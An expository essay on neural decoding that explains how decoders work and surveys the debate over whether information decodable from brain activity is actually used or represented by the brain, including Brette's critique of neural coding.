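# Decodable information versus information the brain uses

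## What a neural decoder does and what using information means

Neural decoding uses a recording of brain activity to predict something in the outside world or something that an animal or person does. The statistical model that makes the prediction is called a decoder. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) gives the typical examples of predicting arm movements from activity in motor cortex, decisions from prefrontal or parietal cortex, and a rat's location from the hippocampus. Engineers use decoders to control robotic limbs and computer cursors, where accuracy is what matters. Neuroscientists also use them to find out what information a part of the brain carries. But the decoder is the experimenter's tool, and the rest of the brain has its own connections to the recorded cells, through which it may extract the same information, part of it, something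 else or nothing. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how much a successful decoder reveals about what the brain itself extracts.

A downstream area is a part of the brain that receives the activity in question as input. Readout is the process by which a downstream area extracts information from that input. Information counts as used when variation in it changes later processing or behaviour because a downstream area reads it out.

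### The recordings

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long, and a fine electrode close to a cell can detect each one. The decoder's input is then usually the number of spikes each neuron fires in a short window. Calcium imaging is slower but often records many more cells. When a neuron fires, calcium enters it and makes a fluorescent indicator brighten, which a microscope films. Montijn, Vinck and Pennartz (2014), in *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, decoded from calcium imaging of the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex.

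Functional MRI needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers, but its resolution is far coarser than that of spike recordings. It measures a change in blood oxygenation that follows neural activity by several seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Glaser and colleagues point out that the same decoding methods work on spikes and on voxels. Voxel results are harder to interpret, because no downstream neuron receives a voxel as its input.

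### Training and testing

An experimenter collects many trials, each pairing a pattern of activity with a known stimulus or action. An algorithm uses some of these trials, the training trials, to adjust the decoder's parameters until its predictions are close to the known values. The experimenter then gives the decoder only the activity from the remaining trials and scores its predictions. The test trials must be separate because a decoder with many parameters can fit the noise in its training data, and so reach high accuracy there even if the activity has no information about the stimulus, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*.

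Because trials are scarce, researchers often rotate which ones they use for testing. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train the decoder on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. Glaser and colleagues warn that even with cross-validation, someone who tries many decoders and reports the one with the best test score has, in effect, fitted the test data too. To avoid this, researchers can use a third set of trials to choose among decoders before the final test.

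Decoding accuracy depends heavily on the choice of decoder. Glaser and colleagues used a 21-minute recording of 164 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex to predict the velocity of a cursor the monkey was steering. On held-out data, a linear method, the Wiener filter, explained 78 per cent of the variance, and a recurrent neural network explained 88 per cent. When they predicted a rat's position from 46 neurons in its hippocampus, the figures were 35 and 62 per cent. Both methods used the same spikes in each comparison, so a decoding score is only a lower bound on the information in the activity, and a low score may only mean that the decoder is poor.

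### An example with two neurons

A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the responses, w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and may compare it with a cut-off. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal a striped pattern tilted at either 0° or 2° and counts the spikes of two neurons. Neuron 1 fires 10 spikes on average at 0° and 14 at 2°, while neuron 2 averages 10 at both. Each count varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2, and this variation has a correlation of 0.8 between the two neurons.

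Neuron 2 alone is useless for telling the patterns apart, but the best linear decoder gives it a weight of −0.4, against 0.5 for neuron 1. The weighted sum then averages 1 for the 0° pattern and 3 for the 2° pattern, and a cut-off at 2 separates them. If shared noise adds four spikes to both neurons on a 0° trial, neuron 1 fires 14 times, which is its average for the 2° pattern, so a decoder that reads only neuron 1 gets the trial wrong. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 14 − 0.4 × 14 = 1.4, which falls on the correct side. Neuron 2 measures the noise, and its negative weight subtracts it. If the noise is Gaussian, the two-neuron decoder is right on about 95 per cent of trials and neuron 1 alone on 84 per cent. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a pair of voxels with this structure to warn against treating a decoder's weights as a map of where the information lies.

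The same example can be written in standard notation that works for any number of neurons. A neuron's tuning curve, f(s), is its mean response as a function of the stimulus s, and f′ is the slope of that curve. Here f′ = (2, 0), because the slope is 2 spikes per degree for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. A noise correlation is the correlation between two neurons' trial-to-trial variation while the stimulus stays fixed, whereas signal correlation is the similarity of their tuning curves. The noise correlation of 0.8 in this example is exaggerated for clarity. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, put the usual averages in cortex between 0.01 and 0.2. The covariance matrix Σ describes this trial-to-trial variation, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal (4 and 4 here) and each pair's covariance off it (3.2).

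Linear Fisher information combines signal and noise in one number:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

J increases with the change in mean response per unit of stimulus and decreases with the noise that could be mistaken for such a change. It equals the inverse variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus (unbiased means correct on average), and the weights w = Σ⁻¹f′/J give this estimate. J is 2.78 for the two neurons together and 1 for neuron 1 alone, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.6° with both neurons and 1° with neuron 1 alone.

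That standard deviation determines the discrimination threshold, the smallest stimulus difference that a decoder or an animal can tell apart at a fixed success rate. At a rate of 68 per cent correct, the threshold equals the standard deviation of the estimate, as Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) set out in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. Other researchers prefer a stricter rate, such as 80 per cent, which gives a larger threshold. An animal's choices also yield a threshold, so experimenters can compare decoder and animal in the same unit.

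Noise correlation helped in this example because the noise affected both neurons while the stimulus affected only one. If neuron 2 had the same slope as neuron 1, correlation would instead lower J from 2 to 1.1, because a shared surplus of spikes would look like a change of stimulus. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) shows that, for two neurons of equal variance, a positive correlation raises J only if it exceeds 2f₁′f₂′/(f₁′² + f₂′²). This threshold is 0 for the slopes in the original example and 1 for equal slopes.

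Now suppose a downstream neuron receives input from neuron 1 but not from neuron 2. The best threshold it can reach from this pair is 1°. The experimenter's 0.6° is correct for the pair but overstates the precision available to this downstream neuron. A decoder can also underestimate the information available downstream. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, simulated 50 neurons with a known J and found that a cross-validated decoder needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to recover 90 per cent of it. An experimenter has a few hours of data, whereas the downstream circuits may have had a lifetime to learn good weights.

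J also leaves out whatever a linear decoder cannot extract. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of V1, whose neurons carry a good deal of linear information about the orientation of an edge. These neurons also carry information about faces, but extracting it takes elaborate nonlinear processing.

### The data processing inequality and the retina

For information of any form, linear or not, the usual measure is mutual information, I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r). H(s) is the uncertainty about the stimulus before anyone looks at the response, and H(s|r) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what later stages can have. If z depends on s only through r, then

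I(s; z) ≤ I(s; r)

No operation on r, whether by a computer or a brain, can add information about s. The theorem means that a decoder's output has no more information about the stimulus than the recording had, so striking reconstructions of what a person saw should be interpreted with some care. Many such decoders include a prior, a built-in expectation of what natural images look like, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that fine detail in the picture may come from the prior rather than the brain region.

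All the information the visual cortex receives about the scene in front of the eyes comes through the retina. By the inequality, anything about the scene that an experimenter can decode from the cortex, including which objects are there, can in principle also be decoded from the retina. Yet the retina does not recognise objects. A decoder of unlimited power could recover object identity at every stage from the eye upwards, so its success would not show where recognition happens. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

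The retina does not encode cats and dogs in a format that makes them easy to tell apart. Each of its output cells responds to light in a small patch of the visual field, so a cat that moves slightly to the left excites a different set of cells, and the patterns for all possible cats are intermixed with those for all possible dogs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder trained on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on fresh responses to the same two photographs, should still succeed in the retina, V1 and the higher visual areas, because two different images evoke different patterns in all of them. Adding photographs does not solve the problem if the same ones appear in training and test. Only a test on new cats and dogs can show whether an area separates the categories or merely responds differently to different images. Many researchers also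 restrict the decoder to a weighted sum, reasoning that a single downstream neuron could compute roughly that.

### Four claims

"This area contains information about X" can mean any of the following, and each claim includes the ones above it:

1. X is decodable from the area's activity.
2. A later stage could read X from that activity.
3. A later stage does read X from it.
4. Behaviour depends on that reading.

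Researchers define these distinctions slightly differently. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists speak of representation, separates mere information, potential use and actual use. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) distinguish a response's sensitivity to a feature, which they measure as I(s; r)/H(s), from its functionality, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "represents" for activity that serves to convey information to downstream regions for successful behaviour. Whether decodability alone could justify that word is a separate question, and critics call the inference from decodability to representation the decoder's dictum.

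Accurate decoding on held-out trials supports the claim that X is decodable, provided that X did not vary together with something else. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment that looks for the neural response to ripeness in apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, a decoder trained to detect ripeness may be detecting colour instead. The experimenter needs some apples that are both ripe and green to tell the two apart.

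A later stage *could* read X only if a pathway leads from the recorded cells to that stage and the stage can perform the operation that extracts X. Anatomy and decoders of limited power both provide evidence about this. The delay between a stimulus and the first spike often carries information about the stimulus, but using it requires knowing when the stimulus appeared. Experimenters know this and can easily overlook the advantage it gives them. A downstream circuit may lack this information, as Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*.

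Panzeri and colleagues build on this case to show how hard it is to establish that a later stage *does* read X. Two neurons both fire early for a green stimulus and late for a blue one, so the sum of their delays identifies the colour. The downstream circuit has no clock, so it can read only the difference between the delays, and the animal's choice depends on that difference. A recording would show that these neurons predict both the stimulus and the choice, but none of the colour information in the delays reaches the choice. To detect this, an experimenter has to check trial by trial whether the animal tends to err when the neurons' activity points to the wrong colour.

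Even if the answer is yes, the recorded cells may hold only a copy of information that influences the choice by another route. Glaser and colleagues' recurrent network, for example, recovered 86 per cent of the variance in movement velocity from 52 neurons in a monkey's somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch and body position. But motor cortex may send somatosensory cortex a copy of its commands before the arm moves, so the information could be there early even if the area plays no part in producing the movement. Researchers have to intervene to rule out a copy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the same test for brains and artificial networks, which is to selectively remove or change the information and see whether the downstream computations change as expected.

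To show that an animal uses X to guide its behaviour, the experimenter has to intervene and then observe what the animal does. A change in the downstream area is not enough, because that area may use X for something other than the task, or a parallel pathway may supply the same information. An impairment after silencing a whole area does not prove that the animal was using X from that area, because the area may have been what Panzeri and colleagues call permissive: it supplies something the task requires, such as attention, but no information about the stimulus. An intervention that shifts one particular feature of the activity, and shifts the animal's choices in the direction that feature predicts, is much stronger evidence, though it is also much harder to carry out.

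## The argument that decodable information need not be represented

When a decoder can predict faces, orientations or choices from a brain region's activity, neuroscientists often report that the region represents them. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind such reports the decoder's dictum. It holds that if an experimenter can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays its part in the system because of that information, so their definition already includes use. Their main target is multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), which decodes information from the pattern of activity across many measurement channels, usually fMRI voxels.

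Ritchie and colleagues cite work from leading laboratories to answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum. Hung and colleagues (2005) decoded the identity and category of objects from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex about 125 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and wrote that their approach could characterise the information an area represents. Woolgar and colleagues (2011) chose MVPA for a set of frontal and parietal regions because older methods had not revealed their "representational content". de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) expect the same objection in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* They reply that researchers keep writing about "the neural representation of X", and that readers in law or economics can't be expected to know this is shorthand. Some decoding studies do not need the dictum, such as those in which researchers decode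 an attended stimulus from V1 more accurately than an ignored one and conclude only that attention affects V1.

### Why linear decoding seemed to be enough

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the case for the dictum from four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, some decoder must be able to recover it, because the rest of the brain has to.
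3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear decoder is similar enough to the brain's own readout that its success shows the format is usable.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding reveals latent information. The premise about populations implies that represented information can be decoded, but the dictum needs the reverse inference, so this premise alone is not enough to support the argument. The premise about format, which resembles the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation, is meant to exclude cases like the retina, where the information is present but in an unsuitable format. The argument therefore depends on using a linear decoder to test whether information is in a suitable format. Many researchers call linearly decodable information "explicit", because a single neuron could roughly read it out.

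The same researchers would reject the dictum for nonlinear decoders. Kamitani and Tong, who pioneered the decoding of orientation from fMRI, warned in 2005 that a nonlinear method might reflect the algorithm's tuning rather than the neurons' tuning. Ritchie and colleagues reject the argument at this step because they think the worry extends to linear decoders. A neuron could compute a weighted sum, but that does not restrict which weighted sum the training algorithm finds. The algorithm adjusts the weights to exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Ritchie and colleagues call such decoders "informationally greedy".

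Visual motion is their clearest example. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond selectively to the direction of motion, but fewer than half of V1 neurons do. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from fMRI with 86 per cent accuracy in V1 and 65 per cent in MT. Wang and colleagues (2014) later found a bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbours, but not in MT. This bias seems to explain the difference and has little to do with how the neurons encode motion. Orientation decoding from V1 raises a similar doubt. V1 certainly represents orientation, but researchers disagree about which signal makes the decoding possible, and it may not be that representation.

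The motion result also counts against a natural revision of the dictum, trusting only the area where decoding works best, because that rule would identify V1 rather than MT as the area for motion.

A decoder can be right about what neural activity represents but still mislead about the format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that used the binary codes of numbers as the "neural" activity and their decimal features as the model of the stimulus. Thirteen, for example, is 1101 in binary, and one ten and three units in decimal. Decoding succeeded because the two systems map systematically onto each other, even though the simulated activity contained no decimal digits.

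Much of this evidence comes from fMRI. A decoder trained on recorded spikes at least gets the kind of input that a downstream neuron gets. But its weights still come from a training algorithm rather than the brain's synapses, so its readout is closer to the brain's than an fMRI decoder's is, but still not the same.

### The experimenter and the cortex as receivers

De-Wit and colleagues describe this gap using Claude Shannon's information theory, which divides communication into a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. They argue that in most neuroimaging, researchers treat the experimenter as the receiver and ask what an outside observer could learn from brain activity. In their view, neuroscientists need to treat the cortex as the receiver and study what other parts of the brain could do with that activity.

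Their first illustration is a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and a heater is the receiver. In the simplest design, the heater is on whenever current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. In a third, only the precise timing of the pulses matters. Someone who measures the current without knowing how the heater responds to it cannot tell which properties of the current are a signal. The same difficulty arises with a V1 neuron that fires vigorously whenever an edge appears. If the next visual area, V2, responds only to the timing of V1's spikes, or to a combination of many cells, the experimenter can decode the edge from this neuron's firing rate even though V2 cannot.

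Encryption shows the opposite case, in which a receiver can use information that an outside observer cannot decode. Suppose a sender writes a message as a string of +1s and −1s and multiplies each one by the corresponding random +1 or −1 in a key shared only with the receiver. The signal alone looks like noise and has zero mutual information with the message, but the receiver can recover the message by multiplying the signal by the key again. If a downstream area receives something like the key from elsewhere in the brain, it may be able to read activity that an experimenter dismisses as noise.

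Each V2 neuron receives input from a small region of V1, whereas an fMRI decoder usually combines voxels from all over V1, so there may be no neuron in V2 that could compute the decoder's weighted sum. V1 also contains a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, so an experimenter can work out where an object is from where in V1 the activity is. But there is no obvious way for a V2 neuron to register how close together two of its inputs lie in V1. De-Wit and colleagues mention DF, a patient with brain damage whose V1 map is intact but who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. An intact map is therefore not sufficient for such judgements, though the damage may have removed whatever normally uses the map.

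De-Wit and colleagues argue that activity without a receiver is not information at all. Shannon's mathematics does not require a receiver, because mutual information depends only on the joint statistics of stimulus and response. A neuron can therefore carry plenty of it even if nothing reads its output. Their thesis is easier to defend as a claim about the information the brain uses. They also concede that Shannon's scheme fits the brain awkwardly, because the world does not send messages and cortical areas influence one another in both directions. The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticizes the idea of a neural code more broadly.

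De-Wit and colleagues use the distinction to propose an experiment. They suggest recording from V1 and a downstream area such as V2 or MT at the same time, and testing whether the overall rate, the timing or a distributed pattern of V1's activity best predicts the downstream response. They cite van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2014), who recorded from V1 and V4, a later visual area. Signals travelled from V1 to V4 in a higher frequency band and from V4 to V1 in a lower one. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4, and inducing low-frequency activity in V4 had a similar effect on V1.

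### What the decoded pattern is about

Even if we knew that a downstream area reads a pattern, we would still not know what the pattern represents. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who scans people while they look at living and non-living things, and trains a decoder to tell the two apart. After she dies, a colleague finds the scans and the pictures but not the labels, notices that the pictures show either small or large things, and trains a second decoder to tell those apart. By coincidence, all the living things were small and all the others large, so the second decoder works exactly as well as the first on the same patterns. Gessell and colleagues call this the problem of cross-cut categories. They compare it to the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai"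 as a rabbit runs past and cannot be certain that the word means "rabbit".

This is also the problem of the ripe red apples, and here a new experiment with large animals and small tools would solve it. Gessell and colleagues agree, but they reply that some other category nobody has thought of may always coincide with the one being tested. They give the example of a 2001 study in which Haxby and colleagues used MVPA to distinguish faces, cats and several kinds of artefact, including bottles, in the ventral temporal cortex. A decade later, Konkle and Oliva found that patterns in much the same cortex depend on whether the pictured object is larger or smaller than a person in real life. The earlier decoder may have responded to an object being smaller than a person, not to its being a bottle. In principle, the objection applies to every experiment, and Gessell and colleagues admit that it probably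 affects all neuroimaging methods. It is stronger when the critic can name the rival category, because then someone can test it.

Their second problem is misrepresentation. Many philosophers hold that a full-blown representation must be able to be wrong, as a fuel gauge is when sediment makes it show fuel in an empty tank. Suppose the living/non-living decoder classifies a cow as non-living. The brain has made a mistake about the cow if the pattern stands for "non-living", but perhaps not if it stands for "large". Nothing in the decoder's output gives a principled reason to prefer either description. The decoder's errors also need not be the participant's, because it may misclassify an animal that the participant recognised.

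A neuroscientist could answer that "represents" means only "reliably varies with", which does not require a capacity for error. Gessell and colleagues think that decoding may fail to establish representation even in this weaker sense. A decoder trained on cats and dogs must label every new pattern "cat" or "dog". If friendliness best separated the training patterns, the decoder may confidently label the response to a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog". The response to a rabbit, which has far more in common with both animals than a teddy bear does, may fall exactly on the boundary if the rabbit is as friendly as it is aloof. A result at the boundary can therefore mean that the new item resembles both categories or neither. In a memory experiment, it could mean that the participant recalled both associated pictures or nothing at all. Gessell and colleagues call this the problem of orthogonalization.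 Researchers now often add a neutral third category, which helps, but they usually don't know which features lead the decoder to assign an item to it.

The last of the four problems concerns null results, because a decoder can fail even when neurons distinguish the stimuli well. If half of the neurons in a voxel prefer one stimulus and half prefer another, the average response may be identical for both. As an example of such a failure, Ritchie and colleagues cite Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), who could not decode face identity from fMRI in the anterior face patches of monkeys, where single-neuron recordings show strong identity signals. Decoding may also fail because the experimenter used still pictures where moving ones were needed, or a linear decoder where the format was nonlinear.

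### Linking the decoder to behaviour

Connecting decoding to behaviour seems a better way to rescue the dictum. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people who were sorting shapes into categories, and could decode the category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex succeeded only on trials where the participant answered correctly, while decoding from early visual cortex worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that the lateral occipital patterns matter for the decision in a way that the early ones may not.

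Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but do not think it is enough. Information in one area may correlate with behaviour because a later area converts it into another format and uses the result. For instance, V1 activity can predict whether a person sees a visual illusion without V1 representing the illusory percept. De-Wit and colleagues also ask which area could combine signals from the whole lateral occipital region, as the decoder did.

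The remedy that Ritchie and colleagues propose is to predict behaviour by way of a psychological model. Psychologists have long asked people to rate how similar things are and then arranged the things as points in a space, with similar ones close together. From the distances in this space they can predict how people will categorise a new item and how long they will take. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a comparable space from brain activity. For every pair of stimuli i and j, the researcher computes how different the two activity patterns are, for example by the distance

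d(i, j) = ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖

Twelve stimuli give 66 such distances, which the researcher can compare with the 66 ratings from human judges. Sha and colleagues (2015) did this with pictures of animals and objects. Where the brain's distances matched the judges', a gradual scale of animacy, with no sharp line between living things and objects, explained them best. Other researchers have predicted reaction times from an activity pattern's distance to a linear decoder's boundary.

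This approach is appealing because people's judgements depend on how their brains read the activity, whereas a decoder's accuracy depends on how the experimenter trained it. Ritchie and colleagues consider it implausible that information in the wrong format would predict behaviour in this way. However, a region that merely held a copy of the relevant activity would have the same distances and pass the same test. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues point out in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that comparisons based on RSA have also produced contradictory findings, particularly between primate vision and artificial networks. Ritchie and colleagues say only that studies using this approach point the way forward.

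### Decodability as defeasible evidence

The best defence of decoding drops the claim that a successful decoder is strong evidence of representation and treats it as defeasible evidence, which later findings can outweigh. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a case of this kind. Decoding shows what information an area contains and something about its format, and the brain might use that information. The test is also conservative. Wrong assumptions about the noise lower the decoder's accuracy on new data, so the decoder is more likely to miss information than to find information that isn't there. A linear decoder's success is more informative than a powerful nonlinear decoder's because a linear decoder can detect only some formats. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that a decoder trained to predict a person's responses, including errors, can serve as an abstract model of how the brain gets from the activity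 to the response.

Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, defends brain scans against the charge that they show only where things happen. She calls the patterns in the scans "proxy vehicles". A vehicle is the physical state that carries a representation's content, and a proxy vehicle stands in for that state. On this view it doesn't matter that no neuron receives a voxel as input, so long as the relations among voxel patterns reflect the relations among the underlying neural states.

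How much a successful decoder should count can be put in Bayesian terms. The odds that an area uses X should increase by the factor

P(decoding succeeds | the area uses X) / P(decoding succeeds | the area does not use X)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that decoding succeeds in 90 per cent of the brain areas that use X and 10 per cent of those that do not. If the odds that an area uses X were even beforehand, a success raises them to nine to one, which is strong evidence. If greedy decoders instead succeed in 60 per cent of the areas that do not use X, a success raises the odds only to three to two. Ritchie and colleagues have in effect argued that the second situation is the common one. They accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence points the same way, so they disagree with the defenders less than the word "false" suggests.

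Ritchie and colleagues say that decoding cannot show that the brain can even use the information, while Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that linear decodability indicates that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read it. For spike recordings, Kriegeskorte and Douglas seem to be right, since a suitably connected neuron could approximate a weighted sum of spike counts. For voxels, Ritchie and colleagues have the stronger position, because the decoder may depend on a feature of the blood supply or of the map that neurons could not access however they were connected.

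### Use as a criterion of representation

Neuroscientists say they are very uncertain about which findings count as evidence for a representation. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend this ambiguity as a sign of science in progress, against critics who want to drop the term. Others have tried to define what should count as a representation, and their criteria include that the brain uses the information.

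In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) distinguish three aspects of representation: correlation with the represented content, a causal role in behaviour, and a purpose that the behaviour serves. Decoding directly tests only the correlation. Requiring a purpose also suggests a way to explain misrepresentation. If some neural activity serves to help an animal escape from hawks, the same activity in response to a kite is an error, however reliably kites produce it.

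In the 2026 version of their paper, Pohl and colleagues describe four dimensions along which researchers can support or criticise a claim about representation. The first is sensitivity, which decoders estimate. The second is specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature explains. The third is invariance, 1 − I(n; r|s)/H(r|s), where n stands for other features. If the feature is ripeness, for example, invariance to colour equals 1 when colour has no effect on the response to apples of a given ripeness. The fourth, functionality, concerns use, and they define it causally, as the response making information about the feature available to other processes, such as those that prepare a movement. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, the philosopher William Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer object that this approach overstates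 how much neuroscientists gain by positing representations.

Pohl and colleagues give two examples of how a response can be related to a feature without being functional. They imagine an experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Activity from the area that represents ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area that has no part in processing ripeness. Another area may monitor what the participant does, and its activity would vary with ripeness because the participant eats the ripe apples. An experimenter could decode ripeness from the neighbouring area or the monitoring area, although neither supplies the information the participant uses to decide.

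## Whether neural coding is the wrong way to describe the brain

Most critics of the decoder's dictum still think that neurons encode things. They object that an experimenter's decoder may extract information that the brain does not. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) makes the more radical claim that coding cannot be the basis for a theory of brain function. He uses "neural coding" to mean the idea that spikes carry messages to the brain about properties of the world. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries and a response from Brette.

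### Correspondence, representation and cause

The claim that a V1 neuron encodes the orientation of an edge can mean that the neuron's firing varies with orientation, that the firing represents orientation for the animal, or that the firing, as a code, causes later activity. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, a commentary critical of Brette, Barack and Jaegle (2019) call these properties correspondence, representation and causality. Brette accepts that neurons have the first, but he thinks the word "code" leads neuroscientists to assume the other two.

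A correspondence between cell activity and some variable is easy to find. The heart's pacemaking cells fire faster when an animal runs, so an experimenter could decode running speed from them, but it would be odd to say that the heart encodes speed. Schultz and Gava object that this is not a reasonable coding analysis because it picks the wrong variables. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) answers that they need to define what makes such an analysis reasonable in the brain.

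Brette's argument about representation starts from the fact that a code is useful only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows because she chose the stimuli, but the animal has only the spikes. If another part of its brain reads the code, that part must already know what an orientation is, and how it knows still has to be explained. Philosophers call this imagined reader a homunculus, a little man in the head, who would need another in his own head. Brette also argues that codes lack the structure to represent relations, such as how a sensory signal changes when the animal moves. He thinks perception is built from such relations.

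Brette objects to the causal claim because a firing rate is a number the experimenter calculates over a stretch of time, whereas neurons react to individual spikes. Brette (2015) had already complained in *Philosophy of the Spike* that researchers debating whether the brain uses firing rates or spike timing look at which of the two varies with the stimulus, when they should ask which has a causal role. A code also suggests a chain from the stimulus through an encoder and a decoder to behaviour, but in a living animal, brain areas influence one another in both directions, and each movement changes what the senses pick up next.

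### An example from hearing

A sound from one side is louder in the nearer ear, and humans and many other mammals use this difference to locate high-pitched sounds. In the lateral superior olive (LSO), a brainstem structure, experimenters found neurons whose firing rate changes steadily with the difference. For decades, the accepted view was that these neurons encode the difference by subtracting the intensity at one ear from that at the other. But Brette notes that they are also sensitive to the sound's overall level, its spectrum, and the small difference in its arrival time at the two ears.

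Some invented numbers show why this matters. Let D be the difference between the ears and L the overall level, both in decibels, and suppose that a neuron's rate in spikes per second is

r = 20 + 2D + (L − 60)

An experimenter who plays every sound at 60 decibels will find that 40 spikes per second always corresponds to a difference of 10 decibels between the ears. Outside the laboratory, the same rate could come from a difference of 5 decibels at a level of 70 decibels, or from a sound straight ahead at 80 decibels. The experimenter can infer the difference from the rate because she fixed the level, but a downstream neuron that receives only these spikes cannot. This is what Brette means when he says that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the spike count does not carry.

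But the downstream neuron has other inputs. There is an LSO on each side of the brain, and a mirror-image neuron on the other side might fire at 20 − 2D + (L − 60). The difference between the two rates is 4D at every level, so a neuron excited by one and inhibited by the other would receive the information. The example is therefore a strong argument against codes in single neurons, but a much weaker one against codes in populations. When two commentators, Lehky and Sereno, proposed population codes, Brette replied that a list of responses is no more structured than a single number. That reply relies on his argument about representation and does not show that populations are as ambiguous as single neurons. However, subtracting the rates works only when there is one sound. With two sounds, or wind, there is no single location for the pair to signal, and an experimenter who plays only one sound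 at a time will not notice the problem.

Sensory adaptation raises a similar difficulty. Many sensory neurons fire less and less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers often say that this increases the information the neurons transmit. Brette objects that this is true only for a receiver who knows how the code has changed. The experimenter knows this, but researchers would still have to show that the animal's brain compensates for the change.

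According to Brette, Franken and colleagues discovered in 2018 that experimenters studying the LSO had been recording from interneurons, which connect locally, and not from the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas. The principal neurons fire only briefly in response to sounds from the side, so earlier recordings had missed them. Brette thinks the old result was so convincing because of the coding narrative. But a neuroscientist who believes in neural codes also has good reason to ask which cells send their output to the next stage. The episode is therefore at least as good evidence for the more modest criticism, that researchers neglect the receiver, as it is for Brette's.

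### Why a better receiver does not satisfy Brette

De-Wit and colleagues propose treating the cortex as the receiver, which a coding theorist could accept without changing their approach. Brette thinks the proposal is still mistaken, because only the experimenter literally decodes. A decoder converts a signal back into the terms of the original message, such as an orientation in degrees, whereas the brain converts its activity into more activity and eventually into movement.

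Brette gives the stretch reflex as an example. When a muscle lengthens, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. He says we can understand this by showing that the circuit and the muscle together settle into a stable state, without looking for a code for stretch in the sensory neuron or a subtraction in the motor neuron.

Pohl and colleagues define a model of the neural code as a mapping g from the activity r to an estimate of the stimulus, ŝ. They add that many decoders are only tools for estimating how much information r carries, and that researchers will have to find out by experiment how complex the brain's own mapping is. They therefore separate the experimenter's decoder from the brain's code. But they still assume that the brain arrives at an estimate, and the reflex seems to work without one.

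The reflex does use information about stretch, though. If the sensory neuron fired less for a given stretch, the muscle would contract less, because the motor neuron receives those spikes. No part of the circuit has to reconstruct the muscle's length in millimetres for this to happen. So we can stop saying that the brain "decodes" and still ask which decodable information it uses. Brette's argument supports describing the brain's use of information by its effects, which is roughly what he recommends.

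### Whether coding misdescribes causes

Barack and Jaegle leave representation aside and reply to the causal argument. Brette had claimed that functions belong to the whole organism, so neuroscientists cannot assign encoding to one part of the brain and decoding to another. Barack and Jaegle point out that biologists routinely assign functions to parts. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goals they serve are the organism's. On some accounts, a part's function is simply what it contributes to the working of the system, regardless of goals.

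Barack and Jaegle also defend explaining a psychological ability by dividing it into simpler ones, then dividing those, until the parts do nothing psychological. This suggests an answer to the homunculus problem, since each reader in the head needs less understanding than the one above it and the last ones need none. They concede that someone still has to determine what the messages are about, which defining encoding and decoding by probabilities does not settle.

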